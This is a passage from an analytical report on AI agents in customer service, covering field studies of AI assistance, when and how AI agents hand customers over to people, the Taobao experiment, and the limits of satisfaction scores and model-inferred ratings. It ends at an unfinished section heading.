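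Surveys show more strain than a few years ago, though they don't isolate AI as the cause. In MaxContact's *Workload squeeze*, a survey of 300 decision makers at British contact centres for 2025–26, 52.6% said staff workloads had increased, up from 42% in 2024. Yearly staff turnover was 31.2%, up from 30.2% the year before. MaxContact sells software to contact centres and recommends AI as a remedy. *Nearly One-Third of Contact Centre Agents Plan to Quit* describes a 2026 report by Verint, another software company, in which 31% of support workers were considering leaving within six months and 61% expected to take on more complex work.

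The same British survey suggests that handle times aren't yet climbing everywhere. *MaxContact Highlights ‘Perception Gap’ Between Stable KPIs & Rising Customer Frustration* reports an average of 7.8 minutes, unchanged from the year before. Perhaps British call centres haven't automated many of their easy calls yet, or tools that help staff have offset the harder mix of calls. An average across 300 organisations can't distinguish between these explanations. To do so, a firm would need its own handle times for each type of contact, before and after automation.

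Taking routine work off staff may also help them handle the rest. During Alibaba's trial of its AI agent, support workers who had the system finished their other chats 1.8% faster and got slightly better ratings for them. If the invented firm's staff sped up by the same 1.8%, it would save about $7,600 a month on hard contacts, far less than the $180,000 that the case mix added to the bill. But Alibaba's AI agent was eligible for less than a tenth of chats, so the effect could be larger, or could reverse, where staff get only hard cases.

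### What AI assistance does for speed

Firms can also give AI to support workers. The tool reads the conversation and suggests replies, and the worker decides whether to use them. Two large studies found that this made workers faster.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support workers, most in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for an American business software company. The company introduced an AI tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The tool's maker had trained the model further on the company's chats, giving extra weight to those of the best performers. Because staff trainers could hold only a few sessions a week, workers on the same team got access months apart, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The economists compared the change in each worker's results after getting the tool with the change among workers who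 didn't have it.

Ni and colleagues ran a four-week randomised experiment at Alibaba in early 2024, before the company's trial of its AI agent. They studied 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job, who handled roughly 2.56 million chats about orders. Alibaba gave 2,895 of them an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of a chat.

| | Software company | Alibaba |
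|---|---|---|
| Time per chat | Down 8.5%, or 3.7 minutes from 43 | Down 1.1%, or 5.7 seconds |
| Other measure of speed | Problems resolved per hour up 15%, from 1.97 | Time to identify the problem down 8.2% |
| Customer ratings | No significant change | Up 0.042 points out of 5 |
| Whether the problem was solved | No significant change in the share resolved, 82% before | No change in the share returning within three days, 38% on average |

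Alibaba's assistant saved little chat time, partly because it helped only at the start, when support workers identify the problem. That step took about 36 seconds of a 466-second chat, and workers often had to wait for a seller or another system to approve a solution. They also used the assistant's suggestions in only about 22% of chats. Alibaba hadn't changed what workers were allowed to offer customers, which may explain why just as many customers came back.

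At the software company, the drop in handle time understates the gain in output. Before the tool arrived, support workers ran chats in parallel, so they got through 2.4 an hour even though each lasted 43 minutes. With the tool, they finished chats sooner and handled more at once, so chats per hour rose by about 15%, nearly twice the percentage fall in handle time.

A 15% rise in output per hour lets a firm answer the same number of contacts with about 13% fewer hours, or 13 people on a team of 100. Alibaba's 1.1% would free about one person, if shorter chats reduced staff work at all. A firm could cut jobs based on the first figure, but the remaining staff would still answer every customer, and neither study tested what happens without them.

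The support workers also filtered what the tool produced. At the software company they followed 38% of its suggestions on average, and the tool gave none when it had too little data on a topic. These results don't show what would have happened if every suggestion had gone straight to the customer. They leave out the errors that support workers caught, which an AI agent working alone could send to customers.

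The averages hide a large difference between workers, which matters for a firm that plans to keep its best people for the hard cases. The least skilled fifth at the software company resolved 36% more problems per hour with the tool. The most skilled fifth did not improve significantly on that measure, and the quality of their work fell slightly. At Alibaba, access to the assistant raised ratings for the lowest-rated fifth of workers by 0.812 points and lowered them for the top fifth by 0.283. Customers of that top group were also slightly more likely to contact support again. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted how the best workers handled several chats at once, since these workers spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly later on.

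The AI tool helped with unusual problems, which are more likely to stay with people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it cut chat time by about 10% on the most common topics and by 14% on moderately rare ones. They suggest the gain was smaller on common topics because support workers already knew how to handle them. They write that their study wasn't designed to measure the effect on employment, and that a firm whose novices become more productive might hire more of them or look for a system to replace them.

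## Handing a customer from AI to a person

In the invented firm's last table, 40,000 hard contacts go straight to support workers, as if someone had sorted them beforehand. In practice, the AI agent often answers first and has to work out during the conversation which customers it can't help, so the firm depends on it to pass them to support workers.

An escalation can fail in four ways. The AI agent may not notice that the customer needs a person. The software may refuse or delay a request for one. The support worker may join without knowing anything about the conversation, or may join after the customer has lost patience. Customers who never get through to a person also raise the containment rate.

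### Refusals, delays and lost context

Firms choose in the software's settings what triggers a handover. Gladly, which sells customer service software, lists three built-in triggers on its help page *Set up when to get more help*: a threat of legal action, an explicit request for a person, and a language other than English. Gladly writes there that clients can't change these defaults, but in a warning just below, it writes that they can edit or remove them. If the warning is right, a client can switch off the rule that customers who ask for a person get one.

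Some systems treat a customer's request for a person as one signal among several. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service system that tracks these requests and its own clarifying questions. The system applies a fixed policy to this record to decide whether to escalate, and resets the record when the conversation moves to a different scenario. This makes sense because a customer who writes "a person in your shop told me this" isn't asking for a transfer. But a firm could also use such a policy, where the law allows it, to make customers ask three times. Some would give up before the third request, and the firm would count them as contained.

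*The five-minute handoff* (Upadhyay, 2026) gives an example of lost context. A customer spends eight minutes explaining a billing problem to an AI agent, which finds the disputed charge, reaches the limit of its authority and offers a transfer. The support worker then joins and asks, "how can I help you today?"

Current products can avoid this by passing information on to the support worker. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) lists three that do. Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. The paper points out that none of this establishes that the worker has understood the problem. A busy worker may not even read the summary.

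Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, surveyed people about "warm" transfers, where the first worker explains the problem to the next one before leaving, and "cold" ones, where the customer arrives without an introduction. People preferred warm transfers even when they had to wait longer. The researchers then modeled a service operation in which chatbots could make only cold transfers. They based the model partly on interviews from late 2022, and that assumption looks dated now that vendors offer conversation summaries.

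Customers may also avoid AI because they expect a handover. In online experiments with real payoffs, people used a chatbot less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time (Kagan, Hathaway and Dada, 2025, *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*). A main reason was that they were reluctant to start with a first stage that might not resolve their request.

Losing context in the handoff also costs the firm money. Suppose all 40,000 hard contacts at the invented firm come through the AI agent, and each customer spends two minutes repeating the problem to a support worker. At 75 cents a minute, that adds $60,000 a month and cuts the $84,000 saving to $24,000.

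### When to hand over

Researchers who study service operations use the word gatekeeper for a first-line worker who either solves a problem or refers the customer to a specialist. In the model that Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, developed, the gatekeeper makes a first diagnosis and may then attempt a solution. The chance of success falls as problems get more complex. Given what the gatekeeper and the specialist each cost, the firm can work out the best share of customers to refer. For a single contact, the logic comes down to a simple rule:

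*hand over if: chance that the AI agent fails × cost of a failure > cost of a person*

At the invented firm, a hard contact costs $10.50 when a support worker handles it. If the AI agent has a 20% chance of getting the contact wrong, and a failure costs the firm $80 in repeat contacts, compensation and lost business, then leaving it with the AI agent costs $16 on average (20% × $80). The AI agent should therefore hand it over. With these costs, a handover is cheaper whenever the chance of failure is above about 13%.

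DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, state the same rule as the confidence a language model needs before it acts alone:

*threshold = 1 − cost of a person ÷ cost of a failure*

With these numbers the threshold is about 87%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost, provided the model's estimates of its own accuracy are right. They also prove that a consistent error in those estimates raises the cost, whether the estimates are too high or too low. An AI agent whose estimates are 10 points too high would put an 80% chance of success at 90%, keep the contact and cost the firm an average of $5.50 more than a handover would have.

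This version of the rule assumes support workers never fail. If they get 5% of the same contacts wrong, a handover lowers the risk by only 15 percentage points, which is worth $12, so it still pays. If they get 10% wrong, the handover is worth only $8 and the AI agent should keep the contact.

A person's time is also more valuable when other customers are waiting for it. Human gatekeepers respond to this pressure. *Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2016) studied 16,355 births at a British hospital where midwives decided when to call in a doctor. When the midwives were very busy, they were 14.2% more likely to refer women with induced labour than when the unit was very quiet. An AI agent doesn't get busy like this, but the staff who take its transfers do. A firm that has cut too many jobs has a reason to make its AI agent wait longer before transferring customers, especially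 when queues are long.

The rule saves the most when the AI agent can tell risky contacts from safe ones. Suppose the invented firm considers giving its AI agent 10,000 of the hard contacts. Half have a 5% chance of failure and half have a 35% chance, so the average is still 20%. The vendor charges $1 for each contact the AI agent keeps.

| Policy | Containment rate | Support workers | Vendor's fee | Cost of failures | Total |
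|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People take every contact | 0% | $105,000 | $0 | $0 | $105,000 |
| AI agent keeps every contact | 100% | $0 | $10,000 | $160,000 | $170,000 |
| AI agent hands over the riskier half | 50% | $52,500 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $77,500 |

Handing over half the contacts is the cheapest policy by a wide margin, and it depends on the AI agent recognising which half.

### Why a low escalation rate looks like success

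A standard scorecard leaves out the cost of failures. Without that cost, having the AI agent keep every contact seems to cost $10,000 and the best policy $57,500. Contacts that the agent wrongly keeps also raise the containment rate, so a manager who rewards containment rewards these mistakes.

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) calls it a common misconception that a high handover rate means the AI has failed. But an AI agent that hands over every customer saves nothing, so to judge the rate, a firm has to know whether the right customers reached a person. *SCOPE* (2026), a system that turns written policies into automatic checks, tests whether the conversation warranted a handover and whether the AI agent's last reply made one. The behaviour passes only if the two answers match. Giving the customer a phone number or a general support address doesn't count as a handover.

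Suppose 300 of 1,000 customer contacts need a person. One AI agent hands over exactly those 300. Another also hands over 300, but only 150 of them needed a person. Both agents have a 30% escalation rate and a 70% containment rate, but the second leaves 150 customers without the help they needed and sends 150 others to staff unnecessarily. Its precision (the share of its handovers that were necessary) and recall (the share of necessary handovers that it made) are both 50%.

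Incentives make this worse. Shumsky and Pinker considered a gatekeeper who knows more than the firm does about both the customer's problem and the gatekeeper's own ability. They showed that a bonus based only on the referral rate doesn't always produce the best result, and that the firm may also have to pay for the number of customers served. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, by Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, tested how people respond to such schemes, after a mid-sized American bank redesigned its call centre incentives. In the experiments, people who faced monetary penalties transferred fewer customers than the paper's model predicted.

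A vendor faces a similar penalty if it earns 99 cents when its AI agent keeps a customer and nothing when the customer asks for a person. Intercom now charges for some completed handovers, which makes its invoices harder to read but gives it less reason to avoid those handovers.

Automated grading can get handovers wrong as well. *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated telephone and shop customers and used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, to judge the results. In some cases the AI agent correctly worked out that a customer's SIM card was locked and passed the customer to a person because it couldn't unlock the card itself. Both judges sometimes marked this as a success and sometimes as a failure, under identical instructions. Rewriting the instructions to say that locked cards require a person reduced the disagreements but didn't end them. GPT-5 also accepted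 some handovers that should have counted as failures. Since hard cases are more likely to need a person, these errors are concentrated in the cases where a firm most needs a reliable grade.

### The Taobao experiment

The most detailed evidence on handovers with real customers comes from Alibaba's August 2024 trial on Taobao, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026. Alibaba had built the AI agent in May 2024, using a large language model that followed the company's standard procedures. The study's 647 workers handled 680,676 chats, of which 39,432 (5.8%) were standardised enough to be eligible for AI.

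A randomly chosen group of 302 workers supervised the AI agent on eligible chats, and the rest worked without it. Two programs monitored the AI agent's chats, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests that had moved beyond what the agent could do. Either program could pass a chat to the supervising worker, who could also take over unprompted. After taking over, the worker finished the chat.

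Wang and colleagues compared how each group's daily results changed from the first two weeks of August, before the AI agent was introduced, to the 17-day trial.

| Effect of having the AI agent | All chats | Eligible for AI (5.8%) | Not eligible (94.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | 3.1% shorter | 15.5% shorter | 1.8% shorter |
| Rating out of 5 | +0.055, not significant | −0.412 | +0.091 |
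| Share of customers returning within seven days | +0.3 points, not significant | +2.3 points, not significant | +0.2 points, not significant |

(The changes in length here and below are converted from the paper's logarithmic coefficients. A coefficient of −0.168, for example, means a length of e to the power −0.168, or about 84.5% of the original.)

Customers whose chats were eligible for AI gave ratings 0.41 points lower, where the average rating was 3.57. The drop doesn't show in the overall figure because so few chats were eligible and ratings for the others improved slightly. Weighting the two effects by their share of chats gives +0.06, almost exactly the overall estimate. A manager who saw only the results for all chats would conclude that AI had made the service a little faster with no loss of quality.

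If both effects stayed the same size as the AI agent took more of the work, the average rating would start to fall once about 18% of chats were eligible. At the invented firm's 60%, it would be about 0.2 points lower. The effects would probably change, because the gain on other chats came from workers who had a little less to do, switched away from each chat less often and spent about six seconds less on other things. Still, a firm that ran a small pilot and looked only at its overall satisfaction score could easily miss a problem that would become obvious after a full rollout. Most customers also left no rating.

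The share of customers who made repeat contact rose by 2.3 points. The rise is not statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from a small fall to a rise of about five points. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and significant. "No significant effect on quality" is therefore a generous summary of the results for the eligible chats.

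### What happened after each kind of handover

The researchers then matched 11,069 of the AI agent's chats with eligible chats from the other group and sorted them by how they went.

| How the chat went | Share of the AI agent's chats | Length | Rating out of 5 | Customers returning within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: the request went beyond the AI agent's abilities | 44.1% | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
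| Emotional escalation: the program detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 50% longer | −0.928 | +6.0 points |
| Worker-initiated escalation | 12.3% | 10% longer | −0.524 | −3.2 points, weakly significant |
| No escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | −0.858 | No significant change |

People had to take over 65% of these chats, even though Alibaba had chosen the easiest chats for the AI agent. The other 35% were contained, meaning the AI agent finished them alone. If every worker had used the system, the AI agent would have finished roughly 2% of all chats this way.

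Technical escalations took longer because the customer had already spent time with the AI agent, but these customers were as satisfied as those whom a person had served throughout. A firm that counts such handovers as failures of the AI agent would be measuring the wrong thing. If staff spend the extra time on the chat, the firm pays for it, but a savings formula that values only the contacts the AI agent keeps omits that cost.

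Emotional escalations went badly on every measure, so Wang and colleagues' paper naturally focuses on them, but they were rare. When each change in rating is weighted by its share of chats, chats without any escalation account for about two thirds of the total drop in ratings, and emotional escalations for less than a fifth. Most of the dissatisfaction came from customers whom neither monitoring program had flagged.

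Wang and colleagues suggest that these customers disliked how the AI agent communicated, since they came back no more often than customers served by people. That may be right, but the result could also occur if the AI agent failed some customers and they gave up. The two explanations call for different remedies, and firms can't tell them apart using ratings and repeat contacts.

The Tuck School of Business, where one of the researchers works, titled its summary *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. That title fits the eligible chats better than the experiment as a whole.

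### Why staff made less effort after late handovers

Workers who took over after a technical escalation sent an average of 10 messages, compared with 8.9 after an emotional one, when they also took slightly longer to reply. Wang and colleagues also had a language model score the workers' messages. After emotional escalations, workers asked fewer useful questions, offered less specific solutions and showed less initiative, but they expressed about as much empathy as in other takeovers.

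The researchers explain this by learned helplessness, the theory that people stop trying when they believe their efforts make no difference. Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, after several unproductive exchanges, when the customer had grown angry. A worker who takes over such a chat may reasonably think it can't be saved. Technical escalations and those that workers started came earlier, while customers were still fairly calm.

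In the published averages, workers' own exchanges made up 43% of an emotionally escalated chat and 65% of a technically escalated one. This implies that customers had roughly seven exchanges with the AI agent before an emotional handover and three before a technical one.

Part of the apparent loss of effort may be due to angry customers leaving sooner, which would give workers fewer chances to write. Pay may have mattered too. Wang and colleagues describe a quality bonus for chats that people handled from the start, but they mention only payment by volume for eligible chats. A worker who expected the same money either way had little reason to struggle with a furious customer. Pay can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the same terms applied to technical escalations, where workers made more effort.

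Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises another randomised trial, by Zhang and Narayandas, in which AI helped people write their replies. According to Wang and colleagues, this help improved speed and customers' mood in some chats but worked poorly when staff had to put right an earlier failure. Giving staff an AI assistant may therefore not make up for a late handover.

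### How far the comparisons can go

Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of the 0.41-point fall in ratings on eligible chats, but not of the differences between kinds of escalation, because those groups formed only after the AI agent had started talking to customers.

Wang and colleagues matched chats on things such as the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past results, but they couldn't match on what went wrong later. A chat counts as an emotional escalation because the customer became frustrated, while its match only started out similarly. Some of those frustrated customers would have become just as angry with a person, for example when told they couldn't have a refund, so the drop of 0.928 probably overstates the harm done by the AI agent and the late handover. The chats with no escalation exclude the difficult cases,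 so a fairer comparison might show an even larger drop in their ratings.

The matched comparisons can be checked by averaging them across the four groups, weighted by each group's share. The average implies that ratings fell by about 0.45 points, close to the randomised estimate of 0.41. The estimate for chat length is further off, at 9% shorter instead of 15.5%, and repeat contacts show almost no change. The matching seems good enough for a rough picture of ratings, but the other figures in the table need more caution.

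The advice to hand over early rests mostly on the worker-initiated group, where ratings fell by 0.524 instead of 0.928. Workers chose those chats, however, and they may have chosen ones they thought they could save. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, explains why such choices are hard to judge. A person picks up cues that an algorithm can't see, but the firm can't verify those cues, so it also can't tell when a person refers customers for selfish reasons. In the simplest case, the algorithm should decide when

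*|a| > √v*

where *a* measures how far people's referrals depart from the firm's interest and *v* is the variance of the information that only people have. Taobao's workers had a reason to step in too rarely, because taking over meant more work for the same fee. If they stepped in anyway when they saw trouble coming, their cues may have been worth having.

Alibaba could test whether earlier handovers make customers happier by randomly varying how sensitive the frustration program is. If customers who reached a person at the first sign of annoyance were happier than those who waited for the usual trigger, the earlier handover would be the reason. Even without that experiment, earlier handovers are a reasonable bet for complaints, since those customers are often angry before they start.

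### Newer models

Alibaba's AI agent dates from 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since. Newer evidence on handovers comes mostly from tests without live customers. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at the British bank NatWest that asks customers about fraud, scams and disputed payments, then directs them to the right team. A separate program looks for customers who should leave the chat, for instance because they seem vulnerable. In the bank's tests, the program's precision and recall both exceeded 90%, so it missed fewer than one in ten necessary handovers.

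The tests relied on set trigger phrases, which real customers don't always use. Frustration was also harder to assess than most things. A model and the bank's own experts agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a conversation was likely to frustrate the customer, compared with 79 to 92% on matters such as factual accuracy. This agreement can probably be improved. Wang and colleagues, using a newer model and carefully worked examples, got it to agree with trained readers on customers' mood in 87% of a sample of chats. But those chats were already finished, and an AI agent has to notice a customer's mood in time to respond to it.

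DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether eight language models follow the gatekeeper rule. Each model made a prediction, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or whether a lender had approved a loan, then chose between acting on it and passing the case to a person. The researchers told the models how accurate a prediction of that kind usually was, and measured the accuracy at which each model handed over half of its cases. This threshold was 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, so it acted on half of its predictions even when they were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The threshold for the smaller GPT-5-nano was 91%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B would have handed over more than half of its cases even with perfect accuracy.

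At the invented firm's threshold of 87%, GPT-5-mini would keep far too many hard contacts and GPT-5-nano would hand over slightly too many. GPT-5-mini would look like the better product by containment rate. Neither matches OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, and none of the tasks was a customer conversation. But larger models in the study weren't consistently closer to the right threshold than smaller ones, so a firm can't assume that an upgrade will fix its handovers and should measure them again after each one.

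The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the model was overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case they compared. GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1% when it was told that a wrong answer cost four times as much as a handover and was given more time to reason. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work through the costs explicitly, and it chose correctly almost every time.

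That model still needed a figure for how often its predictions were right. When it wasn't given one, it assumed a rate, usually between 75 and 85%, and calculated correctly from the wrong number. Using its assumed rate, it made the right decision in only 48 to 68% of cases when a mistake cost four times as much as a handover. A firm can supply the real figure for each type of contact only if it finds out what happened to the customers its AI agent did not hand over.

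## Satisfaction scores and the customers who do not answer

Asking the customer is the cheapest way to find out how a contact went. After the contact, the firm invites them to rate it, usually from one to five. It then reports either the average or the share of good ratings, often fours and fives, as its customer satisfaction score (CSAT).

Satisfaction can be scored as an average rating or as the share of good ratings, and the two can give different results. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 average 3.4, as do ratings of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3, but the share of good ratings (4 or 5) is 60% in the first set and 40% in the second. A manager comparing an AI agent's score with a vendor's benchmark therefore has to know which measure each one uses.

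Some firms also ask customers how likely they are to recommend the company, on a scale from 0 to 10, and report a net promoter score. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 (promoters) minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6 (detractors). If 40 customers in 100 are promoters and 25 are detractors, the score is 15.

Firms often ask this question of customers in general, including many who have never needed help, so the score changes little when service gets better or worse. Suppose one customer in 20 contacted support, and bad service turned a fifth of those from promoters into detractors. The score would fall by only two points. The answers also depend on things support staff don't control, such as price and habit.

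### Who answers, and when

Customers rated 17% of the chats in Alibaba's trial on Taobao. The share was lower at a global consumer-goods firm, where customers rated 537 (about 6%) of the 8,880 chats and phone calls received in 30 days (Hong and Potteiger 2026, *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*).

Some customers who don't answer may never have seen the question. Taobao asks for a rating after the chat ends, and a customer who gives up halfway may have put the phone away by then. A firm deciding whether software can replace staff needs these customers' opinions most. But furious customers may be unusually keen to answer. Intercom argues in Fin's *Understand customer experience at scale with the CX Score* that ratings tend to come from people with extreme experiences. It is therefore hard to guess whether a score is too high or too low.

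Customers can also rate a contact before they know whether it solved their problem. One customer in Hong and Potteiger's data had applied for a free sample and heard nothing. The chat assistant supplied a case number and promised a reply within two working days, and the customer rated the contact 5 without knowing whether the reply would arrive. Another customer gave a top rating after asking for a person, which raised the assistant's score.

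If a firm asks for a rating only at the very end, that one rating covers both the AI agent and the support worker who took over. Hong and Potteiger had to decide which contact a rating belonged to in 11 of the 92 cases with a longer survey, because the customer had been in touch more than once. They linked the rating to the latest contact. A firm that linked ratings this way after every handover would blame its support workers for some of the AI agent's failures.

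Customers also rate how they were treated, whether or not their problem was solved, so a high score is a less reliable sign that the firm's AI agent solves problems.

### What the Taobao ratings can establish

Wang and colleagues had 115,243 ratings, with an average of 3.57 out of 5. The average over all the chats depends on what the other customers would have said:

*average over all chats = 0.17 × 3.57 + 0.83 × average for the unrated chats*

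The overall average would be 1.44 if every customer who didn't answer had given a 1, and 4.76 if they had all given a 5. Neither extreme is believable, but the ratings alone can't rule them out. Collecting more ratings at the same response rate wouldn't narrow this range, because it comes from the 83% who didn't answer.

Only assumptions about those customers, or new information from them, can narrow it.

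| Assumption about customers who gave no rating | Average over all chats |
|---|---|
| None | 1.44 to 4.76 |
| On average, no happier than those who rated | 1.44 to 3.57 |
| On average, within half a point of those who rated | 3.15 to 3.99 |
| On average, the same as those who rated | 3.57 |

Anyone who quotes 3.57 as the satisfaction of Taobao's customers is assuming, usually without saying so, that those who didn't answer were as satisfied on average as those who did. A firm can reduce the uncertainty by phoning a random sample of the people who didn't answer. If 70% of the sample reply, the satisfaction of only about a quarter of all customers remains unknown, and the range of possible averages shrinks from 3.3 points to about one, plus some sampling error.

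Alibaba mainly wanted to compare two groups of workers, and Wang and colleagues report that customers of both rated their chats about equally often. This is reassuring, because a large drop in responses among the AI agent's customers would have suggested that many were leaving in disgust. But the kinds of customers who respond can still differ between the groups.

The customers who answer may differ between the two groups even when response rates are equal, because an AI agent may annoy one customer into giving a bad rating and another into leaving without rating. If the agent could only discourage people from rating, or only encourage them, equal rates would mean that it had changed nobody's decision to rate. The same sorts of customers would then have answered in both groups, and the fall of 0.41 points on chats eligible for AI would be right for them.

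Even then, the result covers only customers who rate their chats. If 17% of eligible customers answered, then without assumptions about the rest, the effect on all eligible customers could be anything from a fall of about 3.4 points to a rise of about 3.3. It seems fair to assume that those who didn't answer didn't react in the opposite way, so a fall is much more likely than a rise, but its size is less certain than the published margin of error suggests.

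Comparing whole groups of workers can also miss a large drop in responses. If the response rate on the 5.8% of chats eligible for AI had dropped from 17% to 10%, the group's overall rate would have fallen by only 0.4 percentage points.

Satisfaction scores could badly mislead the invented firm. Suppose that 17% of customers used to rate its support workers, giving an average of 4.1, and that those customers were typical. The AI agent then takes 60,000 contacts, and customers whose problems were solved are the most willing to answer the survey.

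| What happened | Customers | Share who rate | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 45,000 | 20% | 9,000 | 4.4 |
| Came back | 6,000 | 10% | 600 | 2.0 |
| Gave up | 9,000 | 5% | 450 | 1.5 |
| All | 60,000 | 17% | 10,050 | 4.1 |

The response rate and the score are unchanged, so a manager could announce that the AI agent matches the staff, as Klarna did for its chatbot in 2024. But the average would have been 3.7 if everyone had answered. The customers who gave up are 15% of the total but submitted less than 5% of the ratings. The firm's calculated saving is also still $84,000 a month. Managers check the rating to make sure the saving hasn't made service worse for customers, and here it would wrongly reassure them.

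### Scores that a language model infers

A firm can also have a language model read every transcript and estimate how satisfied the customer was. Hong and Potteiger of Dimension Labs, which sells this kind of analysis, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model gave each contact an overall score from one to five, and separate scores for factors such as the outcome and how much effort the customer had to make.

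Hong and Potteiger compared the overall score with customers' own ratings on 385 chats and found a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In a smaller set of 81 survey answers, the model matched the customer's rating exactly 59% of the time and came within one point 94% of the time. Removing the chats with large disagreements afterwards raises the correlation to 0.914, but they acknowledge that this proves nothing about how well the method works.

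Older software often measures sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the customer's words are. Sentiment is a poorer guide to satisfaction, since someone describing a broken product sounds unhappy even when the help was excellent. In *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), a study of 70,000 support conversations, a model's estimate of satisfaction correlated with customers' ratings at 0.47, against 0.36 for sentiment. When the researchers reduced both measures to good or bad, the estimate agreed with the customer 91% of the time, while sentiment did 74% of the time.

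Inferred scores are attractive mainly because they cover customers who do not answer surveys. Hong and Potteiger's model gave an average of 3.62 to contacts that customers had rated and 2.91 to the rest. (The paper also uses 2.91 for all contacts together, but including the rated ones gives about 2.95.) If Taobao's non-respondents were less happy by the same 0.71 points, the average over all its chats would be about 2.98 instead of 3.57. Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* reports that Intercom's own scoring model also gave higher scores to conversations that customers had rated, by 13%.

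Both companies sell the remedy for the problem they found, though the finding is plausible. More seriously, nobody can check the model on customers who gave no rating. Hong and Potteiger could test it only on those who did, a fairly satisfied minority, and they concede that this makes the size of the gap uncertain. Customers who gave ratings and those who did not may also differ in their mix of chats and phone calls.

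Written comments are also an incomplete record of satisfaction, because people write about what stood out and leave out most of what went normally. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) opens with a baseball fan who rates a day at the stadium 10 out of 10, then writes about the queues, the $40 parking and the loss. A model that reads only the comment predicts a 5.

The model's mistakes matter most when the firm is comparing software with people. Hong and Potteiger read all 83 chats where the model's score and the customer's differed by two points or more. The model scored 39 of them too high, and in 23 of those the chat assistant was fluent and courteous but did not complete the customer's request. One customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack, and the assistant kept offering general guidance. The model predicted a 4, and the customer gave a 1.

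In 29 other chats, the model made the opposite error. It gave low scores because the problems were still unsolved, while the customers gave high ratings for a clear next step. For a firm that wants to know whether problems were solved, the model's scores in these chats were arguably more accurate than the customers' ratings.

AI agents are almost always fluent and courteous, while support workers at the end of a shift sometimes aren't, so a model that mistakes polish for a solution will tend to favour the AI agent. Intercom reports that its model consistently rates conversations handled by Fin higher than customers do. It concludes that customers are harsh on software, and says it sees no sign that those who rate Fin are unusual. Hong and Potteiger's transcripts suggest that the model is too generous. Both explanations could be true. To separate them, Intercom would need to compare each set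 of scores with whether the customer's problem was solved.

Random errors are much less of a worry than a consistent bias towards polite software, which would remain however many transcripts the firm scored. In *Testing the Testers* (2025), a comparison of tools for checking voice AI, one tool's predicted ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.54 points. That is too much for judging a single call, but random errors of that size would largely cancel out over thousands of calls.

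Clients can also change the result afterwards. Intercom lets them exclude a conversation by tagging it if they dispute its score. This helps correct mistakes, but a team whose targets depend on the overall score has more reason to look for mistakes in low scores than in high ones.

### A year of customers' last messages

Some researchers avoid surveys by measuring the customer's mood in the chat itself. Zhang and Narayandas (2026) did this in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, a field experiment published in *Management Science*. They studied 138 support workers at a company that sells weekly meal deliveries, and 256,934 chats between December 2020 and November 2021. Starting on January 18, 2021, workers received an AI tool that suggested replies, on randomly assigned dates, until everyone had it. They compared workers who had the tool with those still waiting for it.

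Workers with the tool replied 22% faster. The sentiment of the customer's last message rose by 0.45 on a scale with a maximum of 2, after adjusting for how the customer sounded at the start. Other estimation methods gave 0.42 and 0.28, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. As in the other studies of AI assistance, a person sent every reply.

The measure needs no survey, but it can still be wrong when a customer leaves without replying. Workers usually asked whether there was anything else, and many customers answered with some form of "Thank you". If a customer didn't answer, their previous message counted as the last one, even if it was an unanswered question. Zhang and Narayandas describe this as rare, but it could be much more common with an AI agent, since customers have less reason to say goodbye to software.

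In their web appendices, Zhang and Narayandas also examine how customers respond to workers' manner. They had a language model label workers' messages as showing empathy, giving information or offering a solution. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in empathetic messages was associated with an improvement of 0.38 in the customer's closing mood, compared with 0.08 for messages offering solutions. These are only associations, and the model sometimes labelled ordinary courtesies as empathy, but the gap is large.

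Repeat complaints show most clearly the difference between improving customers' mood and solving their problems. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, AI help barely improved customers' sentiment in these chats. The appendices imply a gain of about 0.26, compared with 0.41 when customers wanted to cancel, though the estimate for repeat complaints is imprecise. Workers with the tool gave these customers more information but hardly any more solutions. When one customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries because of a new warehouse, the company offered credits, which the customer said were "not a solution". Sentiment scores could rise across hundreds of such chats even if the warehouse kept making the same mistakes.

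### Whether customers mark AI down

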